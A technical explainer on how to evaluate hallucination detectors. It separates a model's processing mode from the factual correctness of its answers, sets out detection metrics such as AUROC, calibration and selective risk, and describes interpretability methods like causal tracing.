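# Evaluating hallucination detectors against the factual correctness of model outputs

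## What hallucination detectors detect, and what counts as a wrong answer

A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a language model offers as fact. The text around it is usually fluent and plausible, so the error is hard to spot by reading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

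A hallucination detector is a program that scores each answer a model gives for how likely it is to be false, so that someone can check the answer, withhold it or attach a warning. Some detectors use only the text. Others read the model's internal state while it writes, and they may be detecting how the model arrived at the answer, whether by using an association stored in its parameters (the numbers that training sets), by applying a rule of thumb or by guessing. A detector can be very good at identifying how the model arrived at an answer and still make many mistakes about whether the answer is true.

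### How a model writes, and what a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to these numbers, computed partly from the list itself and partly from information in earlier tokens, which a step called attention brings in. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

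In factual recall, a model adds stored facts to its hidden states as it processes a prompt. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) works through an idealised case, the words "Michael Jordan plays". By the time the model has processed "Jordan", the hidden state there contains a pattern for the athlete, rather than just two ordinary names. The weights of a layer link that pattern to facts about him, and the layer adds those facts to the hidden state whenever the pattern is active. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a similar three-step account for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers add attributes of the person to the hidden states of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the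 prompt, and the model writes "Honolulu".

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a label. In the set-up that *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes, a model answers a question, the answer gets a label of correct or incorrect, and the probe has to predict that label from the hidden states alone. The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p fits the labels on a set of examples. The trained probe can then score new answers.

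*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages the hidden states of the response tokens at one layer into a single list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model, then puts the numbers on a common scale and fits the formula above. Once the model has read a response, scoring it takes under half a millisecond. Such a probe can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the hidden states. A larger network might compute the label itself, so a good result would reveal less about the underlying model.

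A probe learns whatever its labels track, using any features that predict them, so it need not detect truth. *Masked by Consensus* divides the contents of a hidden state into features of the question that any model would represent, such as its topic, and states specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved something from memory. If a model answers most questions about minor footballers incorrectly, a probe can predict those errors well by detecting that a question is about a minor footballer. Azaria and Mitchell were the first to apply probes to this problem, according to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), and their classifier told true statements from false ones more accurately than output probabilities did. This result doesn't show which property of the statements the classifier used.

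### Mode, uncertainty and truth

The processing mode of an answer is the kind of internal process that produced it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the query "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and the completion "Sweden". A model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have no information about her and infer the answer from her Swedish-sounding name. The output is correct either way, so it doesn't show which process produced it.

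Uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. It does not correspond neatly to mode, because a rule of thumb can produce very steady answers. Saynova and colleagues collected their rule-of-thumb cases by asking about invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything, and keeping the predictions that recurred across several rewordings of the question. Uncertainty does not correspond to truth either. Badu (2026) points out in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* that a model can write a wrong name with hardly any spread in its probabilities, while a harmless choice between two phrasings produces a lot of it.

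Factual correctness depends on the answer and the world, not on the model's inner workings. Combining correctness with mode, simplified here to whether the model recalled the answer, gives four cases.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | A fact recalled: "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" | A false association recalled: "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" |
| **Not recalled** | A lucky guess: a date for Kalai's birthday that happens to be right | A wrong guess: "3 July" for Kalai's birthday |

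The Chicago example comes from Cheang and colleagues, who call such an answer an associated hallucination. Obama's name and the city often appear together in training text, so a model can strongly associate them and answer "Chicago" when that is wrong. In the bottom row, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which is a fair sign that it had no stored answer.

A detector that always identified the mode correctly and flagged every answer the model did not recall would pass Honolulu and flag 3 July, as it should. It would also pass Chicago, a wrong answer the model recalled, and flag the birthday that happens to be right. Identifying the mode more accurately could not fix these two errors, because the detector already makes no mistakes about it.

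How much this matters depends on the questions. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions from stored associations, getting 54 right, and guesses at the other 40. If those 40 ask for birthdays, almost every guess is wrong (Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong dates for each right one). A perfect mode detector, which flags every guess and nothing else, then catches about 40 of the 46 errors with almost no false alarms. If the 40 are yes-or-no questions, about 20 guesses are right, so the same detector flags 20 correct answers along with 20 wrong ones. In both cases it misses the 6 recalled falsehoods. Any test of a mode detector includes some such mix of questions, whether or not its designers chose it deliberately.

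### Correct, or faithful to a document

Many systems give the model a document and ask it to answer from that document. The natural standard for these systems is faithfulness, which means the document supports the output. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary states that the regulator rejected it. That summary is unfaithful, and it is also false if the article is accurate.

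Faithfulness to a document and factual correctness can conflict when the document is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, with a question asking where, according to the text, the Games took place. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the text, which supports the false answer "Mars". A detector that compares answers with the document should flag "Paris", but one that looks for falsehoods should not.

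Bang and colleagues would call "Paris" a hallucination here because they define hallucination as inconsistency with the prompt or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives an outdated, false answer when it names Tokyo as the latest host, but it does not hallucinate. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination under the definition adopted at the start, which is a false statement offered as fact. Neither definition is wrong, but a detector's score under one does not carry over to the other.

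Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to unify existing definitions in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated reference, which may be the real world, a database or a single article. Whoever designs the test must also state which parts of the reference the model can see and which source takes precedence when two disagree. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination, while one who works on general questions would not.

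### Hypotheses

Outputs also differ in whether they assert something or only conjecture it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts* compares asserting that a black hole sits at the centre of the Milky Way with conjecturing it. Both are correct if the black hole is there, but "How do you know?" is an odd reply to the conjecture, because only the assertion is presented as knowledge. Someone who conjectures should still have some reason, but if there is no black hole, they were wrong without having presented a falsehood as fact.

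A conjecture may turn out to be true. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) asked a system built on a language model how a certain family of mobile genetic elements could spread across bacterial species. Experiments had taken years to answer this question, and the result was still unpublished. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism that the experiments had confirmed. A detector that flags everything except factual recall would presumably have flagged that hypothesis.

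Proposing a hypothesis is a processing mode, and any failure lies in how the model presents the hypothesis. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) locates the error at the point where the model outputs content it generated without evidence as if evidence supported it. Generating the content is what such a system is for. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so a grader who reduces both to "X" changes what the model wrote. They add that "likely" gives a grader nothing definite to check unless the model attaches a figure, such as 70%.

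Benchmarks differ in how they treat wrong answers that express doubt. *HalluScore* (2026) counts them as errors but not as hallucinations. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) grade the content of any reply that commits to an answer and record hedging separately. Recording it separately seems better, since anyone can still work out a count like *HalluScore*'s afterwards.

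Models seldom indicate when they are guessing. Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?", without the chief's name). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to identify most of the errors. This is one reason to look for signals of error other than the wording.

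### The basic test

Detectors get their signal from four main sources. Probability-based methods treat an answer as risky when the model gave its tokens low probability. Sampling-based methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Probes read hidden states, as described above. Mechanistic analysis traces or alters the steps inside the model. For example, Cheang and colleagues block the flow of information from the name in a question and measure how much the output changes. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) includes another approach in its comparisons, asking the model whether its own answer is correct.

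All of these detectors can be tested the same way. Evaluators have a model answer questions with known answers, label each answer correct or wrong without consulting the detector, and check whether the detector gives the wrong answers higher scores. The result is often summarized as a single number, the AUROC. Cheang and colleagues turned entries from Wikidata, an open database of facts, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, had two models complete them by always choosing the most probable token, and checked the completions against the database.

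The test should use answers the model itself produced, because reading a false sentence written by somebody else is a different task from producing a falsehood, and a detector may succeed on the first and fail on the second. The labels also have to record only whether each answer is true. If every wrong answer in a test concerns a person the model has no information about, then the wrong answers are the same as the answers that were not recalled, and a pure mode detector, which tracks only recall, gets a perfect score. Only a test with answers in all four cells of the table can distinguish detecting wrong answers from detecting answers that were not recalled.

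Even careful human labelling can be wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies they both graded, but a later audit found that they had shared a mistake. They had marked most replies that only asked for the missing detail as wrong answers, when the rubric called for a third category, abstention. The audit moved 247 of the 1,420 factual replies into that category. Under the original labels, a detector would have lost marks for not flagging a sensible request for clarification.

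## How to measure whether a detector finds wrong answers

Once each answer is labeled correct or wrong, we can test a detector by counting how many of each it flags. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, an error rate of 20%. The detector scores every answer and flags those above a threshold. It flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones. These numbers are invented but realistic, because a probe for made-up details in long answers performs at close to these rates.

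### Counting at one threshold

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 140/200, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 80/800, or 10%. Both rates are needed because a detector could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging every answer. A developer can use them to work out how many wrong answers will reach users and how many correct answers the system will hold back.

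Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 140/220, or 64%. It matters most to fact-checkers who review the flagged answers. Users who see only the unflagged answers need to know the error rate among those. Here, 60 of the 780 unflagged answers are wrong, or 7.7%, compared with 20% of all answers.

Papers often summarize these counts as accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of answers that the detector puts on the right side of the threshold, (140 + 720)/1,000, or 86%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here 0.67. Neither measure shows how much damage each kind of mistake does, which may be very unequal. If a missed error does five times the damage of a false alarm, the detector's mistakes do 60 × 5 + 80 = 380 units of damage, compared with 1,000 for showing every answer unchecked, so the detector is well worth using. If a false alarm does five times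 the damage of a missed error, the detector's mistakes do 60 + 80 × 5 = 460 units, compared with only 200 for showing everything, so using the detector is worse than having none.

### The effect of the error rate

Precision depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If e is the error rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = eD / (eD + (1 − e)F)

The table keeps D at 70% and F at 10% and changes only e, again for 1,000 answers.

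| | 5% wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 35 of 50 | 140 of 200 | 350 of 500 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 of 950 | 80 of 800 | 50 of 500 |
| Precision | 27% | 64% | 88% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 1.7% | 7.7% | 25% |
| F1 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 95% | 80% | 50% |

A test set with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers overstates a detector's precision on models that are wrong less than half the time. If a detector has 88% precision on such a set, nearly three in four of its flags will be false alarms on a model that errs 5% of the time. At that error rate, the detector is also less accurate than a program that flags nothing.

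*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.931 on HaluEval, a benchmark with balanced classes, and gives F1 as well because errors are distributed unevenly in real use. But F1 also depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the test. In the table, F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.39 with no change in the detector. It is better to take D and F from the test and put the error rate expected in use into the formula. This works only if the wrong answers in use resemble those in the test. The mode detector described earlier, for instance, rarely raised false alarms on birthdays but often did on yes-or-no questions.

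Error rates can differ widely within one benchmark. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) had four small models answer 50 questions in each of three domains, giving 200 answers per domain. The error rate in the worst domain was 37 times that in the best, so the best domain can contain at most five wrong answers. A single precision figure for all three domains would not show a detector's precision in any one of them.

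### Ranking answers without a threshold

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar) plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_wrong > s_correct) + ½ P(s_wrong = s_correct)

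The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. In 140 × 720 of them (63%), the wrong answer is above the threshold and the correct one below, so their order is right. In 60 × 80 (3%), the positions are reversed, so the order is wrong. The order of the other 34% depends on how the scores are ranked within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, which we can't tell from the counts. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. If the scores of wrong and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width, it is about 0.90.

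AUROC is useful for choosing between detectors before setting a threshold. It compares a detector's scores for each pair of wrong and correct answers, so adding more correct answers of the same kind to the test set leaves it unchanged. This makes it fairer than precision or F1 for comparing how well detectors rank answers across test sets with different error rates.

AUROC does not measure a detector's performance at any particular threshold. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.80. Detector A gives 60% of the wrong answers higher scores than every correct answer, and its scores for the remaining wrong answers are no better than random. Detector B gives every wrong answer a high score, but it gives equally high scores to 40% of the correct ones. On 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, A can flag 120 errors with no false alarms but misses the other 80. B can catch all 200 errors, but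 it also flags 320 correct answers. A better suits a publisher who wants to correct obvious mistakes with little effort, and B better suits a hospital that can't tolerate a missed error. AUROC also doesn't account for the error rate in use or the harm caused by missed errors and false alarms.

When most of a system's answers are correct, the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate is often more useful. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 60% of errors and B catches 2.5%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses this measure for detectors that look for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. It reports detection rates at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real inputs are harmless and even a modest false alarm rate may make a safeguard unusable. The same reasoning applies to a factual assistant that is usually right.

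Another common summary is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve plots precision against the detection rate, which is also called recall in statistics. The area is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. A random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the error rate, which is 0.2 in the example and 0.5 on a balanced test, so an AUPRC should be reported with the error rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. One model gave wrong answers 76.5% of the time. On this model's answers, a detector called RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37, clearly worse than chance. Its AUPRC was still 0.73 because most of the answers were wrong, and random scores would get about 0.77.

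In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues prove that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC when one class is rare, although researchers often recommend it when errors are rare. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) recommends it for hallucination detection in general, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for finding the few made-up tokens within a response. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where the positive label is common. For a hallucination detector, those would be the topics on which the model errs most. A user who already distrusts the model on obscure footballers, and mainly wants protection on familiar topics, would want the opposite emphasis. AUPRC is still reasonable for planning a review of flagged answers,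 provided the test has about the same error rate as the system in use.

### Withholding answers

In selective answering, the system shows only answers that score below the threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, coverage is 78% and selective risk is 7.7%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) build the risk-coverage curve in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* by sorting answers from lowest to highest score and computing the risk at each level of coverage. A smaller area under the curve is better.

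Even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve. Once the system has shown all the correct answers, any further coverage has to come from wrong ones. For a large test with error rate e, the area for a perfect ranking is

ideal area = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

which is 0.021 when e is 0.2. Phillips and colleagues subtract the ideal area from the detector's and report the excess. A random ranking has an area of 0.2 and so an excess of 0.179. If the detector in the example gives only a yes or no, and the order within each group is random, its area is 0.092 and its excess 0.070. The excess area helps a developer choose a detector for selective answering before anyone has set a limit on risk.

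Once a limit on risk is set, it is simpler to report the largest coverage that stays within it. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) use a limit of 20% in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They tested twelve open-weight models that answer questions about images, and on average 61% of the answers were correct. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would let a model answer 76% of the questions within the limit. The best single method reached 46%, and Seifi and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is ready for safe deployment. The limit must be lower than the model's own error rate. Otherwise a system can meet it by answering every question, as it could with a 20% limit in the 1,000-answer example.

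### Stated probabilities of error

Some detectors give a probability of error that people are meant to take literally. Calibration is the agreement between that probability and the observed frequency: of the answers with a stated risk of 30%, about 30% should be wrong. The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers with similar stated probabilities into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p_b − w_b|

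Bin b holds n_b of the N answers, p_b is their average stated probability of error, and w_b is the share of them that are wrong. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is wrong and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.

Calibration matters for decisions about individual answers. If missing an error is five times as bad as having to check an answer, any answer with a risk of error above 20% is worth checking, but only if the detector's risk estimates are accurate.

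Good calibration doesn't require the ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. A program that assigns a 20% risk to every answer in the example has an ECE of zero but is useless. Its Brier score is 0.16, while the detector scores a better 0.106 if it assigns 64% to the answers it flags and 7.7% to the rest. For this reason, Seifi and colleagues print the scores of a constant prediction next to those of each method. In Cherif's benchmark, the best-calibrated method was semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Its ECE was 0.083, but another method ranked answers better.

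Calibration also depends on the error rate. If the model errs on only 5% of answers, 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, far below the stated 64%. A developer then has to refit the probabilities on answers from the new setting.

### Thresholds and uncertainty intervals

A threshold tuned on the test answers will look better there than on new answers, so Phillips and colleagues tune it on separate labelled answers. For a target risk α, they pick the largest threshold at which the error rate among the answers shown is at most α, and then measure the actual risk on the test set. They repeat this for targets from 5% to 30% and call the average gap between target and actual risk the target calibration error. A developer who has promised users a maximum error rate needs this measure. If the system withholds every answer, Phillips and colleagues count its risk as the model's ordinary error rate,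 so results for very strict targets need some caution.

Seifi and colleagues pool up to 60 answers from each benchmark, use them to choose one threshold for each model and method, and apply that threshold to every benchmark. This is a harder test than tuning the threshold for each benchmark, and probably closer to real use in a product that gets questions of every kind.

Even the direction of a detector's score needs to be checked on data outside the test set. In Cherif's study, three of the six methods gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Reversing the scores fixes this, but deciding to reverse them after looking at the test labels means fitting the detector to the test set.

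A test measures the detection rate more precisely when it contains more wrong answers. If a detector catches 140 of 200 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If it catches 35 of 50, the interval runs from about 57% to 83%, even if the test also contains 950 correct answers. Low false alarm rates are also hard to measure precisely, because a 1% rate on 800 correct answers depends on only the eight highest-scoring ones.

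The usual way to compute a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes the AUROC perhaps 1,000 times, then takes the middle 95% of the results. If several models answer the same questions, as in Cherif's study, resampling whole questions with all their answers is safer, because answers to the same question are not independent.

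### Added value over a baseline

A high AUROC may reflect something that a much cheaper method would have found. One obvious baseline is the model's own probability for the answer it wrote. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score costs nothing extra:

baseline score = −(1/L) Σ log p(token)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and a higher score means a less probable answer. If hidden states hold extra information about errors, a probe that reads thousands of numbers per token should beat this score by a wide margin.

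The other baseline uses only the text of the question and answer. If it does as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the internal state contributed. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes this comparison among three checks that every result with an AUROC above 0.85 must pass. The lower end of the result's bootstrap interval must be at least 0.80. The AUROC on randomly shuffled labels, averaged over 30 shuffles, shows what chance produces. The result must also differ from a text-similarity baseline by at least 0.05, and a smaller gap marks it as a possible artefact of the test set.

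These checks are sensible, but they have two limitations. The bootstrap resamples the test answers but does not retrain the probe, so the interval omits the variation from training. Also, the probe cannot beat the text baseline by a fixed gap of 0.05 when the baseline already scores above 0.95. In that case, the test set is too easy to show whether the probe adds anything.

Comparing two AUROCs can also miss a real contribution, because a detector with a lower AUROC than the baseline may still catch errors the baseline misses. A more direct test is to fit one small classifier on the baseline score alone and another on both scores, then compare the two on fresh answers. Phillips and colleagues combine an uncertainty score and a probe's score in this way. They point out that they trained the combination on the same answers as the probe, which makes their results slightly optimistic because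 a probe's scores are more accurate on its training answers than on new ones.

Adding signals to a detector doesn't always improve it. The study of HaluEval combined several signals, including the response's similarity to its source text, which had an AUROC of about 0.38 on its own. The combination matched the best single model's accuracy of 0.931, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.960 versus about 0.977 for the best single models.

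A detector's gain also has to be large enough to justify the extra computation. On short answers, the best method in Seifi and colleagues' comparison reached an AUROC of 0.76 and took eleven times as much computation as a plain answer. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.75 and took twice as much as a plain answer.

### What recent benchmarks report

Many benchmarks report AUROC and few or no other measures. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, code and tool use. Their main measure is AUROC, and the only other measure they describe is computing time. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses AUROC, accuracy and F1, as does the HaluEval study. *The Illusion of Progress* and the endoscopy benchmark use AUROC and AUPRC.

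A few papers report additional measures. Cherif adds calibration and bootstrap intervals. Seifi and colleagues report coverage at 20% risk, accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Phillips and colleagues add excess area and target calibration error, and with these measures they found that uncertainty scores alone were insufficient for strict selective answering.

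The extra measures can change which detector looks best, as in Seifi and colleagues' results for sentence-length answers. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true". The other tells the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when it is unsure.

| Sentence-length answers | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own answer | 0.72 | 65% | 71.0% |
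| Model may reply "UNKNOWN" | 0.67 | 34% | 76.0% |
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.60 | 19% | 61.1% |

The self-judging method is ahead on ranking and coverage, while the "UNKNOWN" method is well ahead on accuracy. The models were right 68.7% of the time on these questions, so a detector that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy. That is close to the self-judging method's accuracy and well above the third method's, even though the third method's AUROC is above chance.

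### A model's hallucination rate is a different quantity

News about hallucination usually concerns how often a model makes things up, which is a property of the model and not of any detector. Even that number depends heavily on its definition. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

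incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. Among the remaining questions, it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models differed widely. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, and dividing that by the 32% it didn't answer correctly gives a rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which means it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon but also made over four times as many errors.

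Changing the definition of a hallucination and the test questions can change the measured hallucination rate more than switching to a new model does. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 4.2%, before the company revised the figure.

None of these rates measures how well a detector finds errors, but changing the model to lower them can also change the detector's results. In the earlier birthday example, with 6 recalled falsehoods and 40 guesses, the model's hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's formula is close to 100%, and a perfect mode detector catches about 87% of the errors. If the developer trains the model to decline whenever it has no stored answer, the hallucination rate drops to 6/46, or 13%. The same mode detector now catches none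 of the errors, because the only ones left are the six recalled falsehoods.

When a benchmark removes abstentions before scoring, as Li and colleagues do, a model that often declines to answer leaves fewer errors for the detector to find than a model that always guesses, and those errors may be harder to detect. A detector's score on one model is therefore weak evidence about its score on another, even when both models were asked the same questions.

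## Sorting answers into recall, rule of thumb and guess

Scoring a detector of processing mode requires a set of answers whose modes are already known, and the text of an answer doesn't reveal its mode. Saynova and colleagues made an early attempt to build such a set in 2024. Their method, PRISM, is used to collect prompts separately for each language model, based on whether the model seems to recall a fact, apply a rule of thumb, guess, or just continue a piece of text. They built sets for GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, and for two sizes of Llama 2. They did so because earlier studies of factual recall had selected facts a model completed correctly and assumed it had recalled all of them.

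### How PRISM assigns a mode

PRISM first checks that the model is completing a fact. The prompt must name a subject and a relation, as in "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", and the predicted next word must be of the right type, here a country. The generic text class consists of Wikipedia sentences cut off where the next word is neither a name nor a number.

The next test is whether a prediction is stable across wordings. Each of the seven relations has at least five, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction passes if it is among the model's three most probable next words for at least five wordings. If it appears for only one, PRISM classifies it as a guess. For example, GPT-2 XL predicted "Russia" for only one wording, "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" (the right answer is Berlin).

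The last test checks for surface cues that could produce a stable prediction without knowledge of the subject. One filter flags text that the subject and the prediction share, such as "Hell" as the birthplace of the invented Olre Hellspirit. A second prompts the model for where a name is common and checks whether the original prediction is among its ten most likely replies. A third replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as "Canada" did for the citizenship of an invented Balo Windhair.

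A cue may be present without the model using it, so PRISM also uses a subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, as a proxy for the model's knowledge of it. The guess class contains only subjects with a fame score below 1,000, and the exact fact recall class only those with a score above 1,000. The rule-of-thumb class, which PRISM calls heuristics recall, contains only invented subjects.

The filters miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 stable completions about invented subjects that none of the filters accounted for, such as giving "philosophy" as the field of Nina Schopenhauer. Saynova and colleagues dropped these cases, but a similar shortcut about a real and famous person would be classed as exact recall. Some labelled predictions are only the model's second or third choice, so the model would not have written them if it always took the most probable word.

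### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which finds the hidden states that matter most to a prediction. It runs the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", under three conditions.

In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses most of its information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less probable. In the third run they keep the noise but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer, and continue the computation from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information needed for the prediction. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where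 the model carries this information.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. To see which part of a layer was responsible, they restored its two steps separately: attention, and the feed-forward step or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability to 15.0%. As a share of the loss, this is

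normalised effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / |P_clean − P_corrupted| = (15.0 − 8.5) / (27.0 − 8.5) ≈ 0.35

Attention at the same token recovered far less, and Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts. Saynova and colleagues use the normalised version because raw differences give most weight to prompts where the model is very confident.

### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows where information is located. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to show which routes the information takes to the answer. At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights. The researchers add minus infinity to a chosen token's score, which makes its weight zero, so the last token of the prompt can't take in anything from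 it at that layer. They do this over a window of neighbouring layers (nine for GPT-2 XL), measure how much the probability of the original prediction falls, and then move the window.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%, and blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues also used only correct predictions. The method blocks only the direct route within the window, so information that has already passed to another token can still reach the end of the prompt.

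### Different traces for different modes

Saynova and colleagues applied both methods to each PRISM class. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The two Llama 2 models gave similar causal traces.

| Class | Most important states in causal tracing | Fall in probability when blocking the subject | Fall when blocking the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 7% | 50% |
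| Guess | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Rule of thumb | No single position | Almost none | 20% |
| Exact recall | Last token of the subject, middle-layer MLPs | 80% | Smaller than for guesses |

The peak at the last subject token in the middle layers appears only for exact recall. This supports the idea that those layers supply stored facts, since they have little effect when the model has no fact to recall.

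The rule-of-thumb results are harder to interpret. Blocking the subject made predictions based on the prompt's wording more probable, as expected if the subject only interferes with them. But it barely lowered the probability of predictions based on a person's name, which must depend on the subject. The name's influence may have reached the end of the prompt through other tokens.

When Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 exact recalls, 340 rules of thumb and 330 guesses, the middle-layer peak reappeared, although the rules of thumb and guesses, two thirds of the pool, do not show it on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore look like factual recall even when many of the answers are rules of thumb or guesses.

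They also re-examined the 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, the dataset behind the original causal tracing work. In 510 of them the filters found a surface cue that probably explains the answer, and in 365 the subject is so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. The two groups share 172 items. That leaves about 478 items, or 40%, with well-known subjects and no detected cue. Some of those may be guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and so allows no stability test. The label "correct" is also loose. Eight items contain the word "not", and in one of them "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of medicine" is marked as correct.

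### A classifier built on the traces

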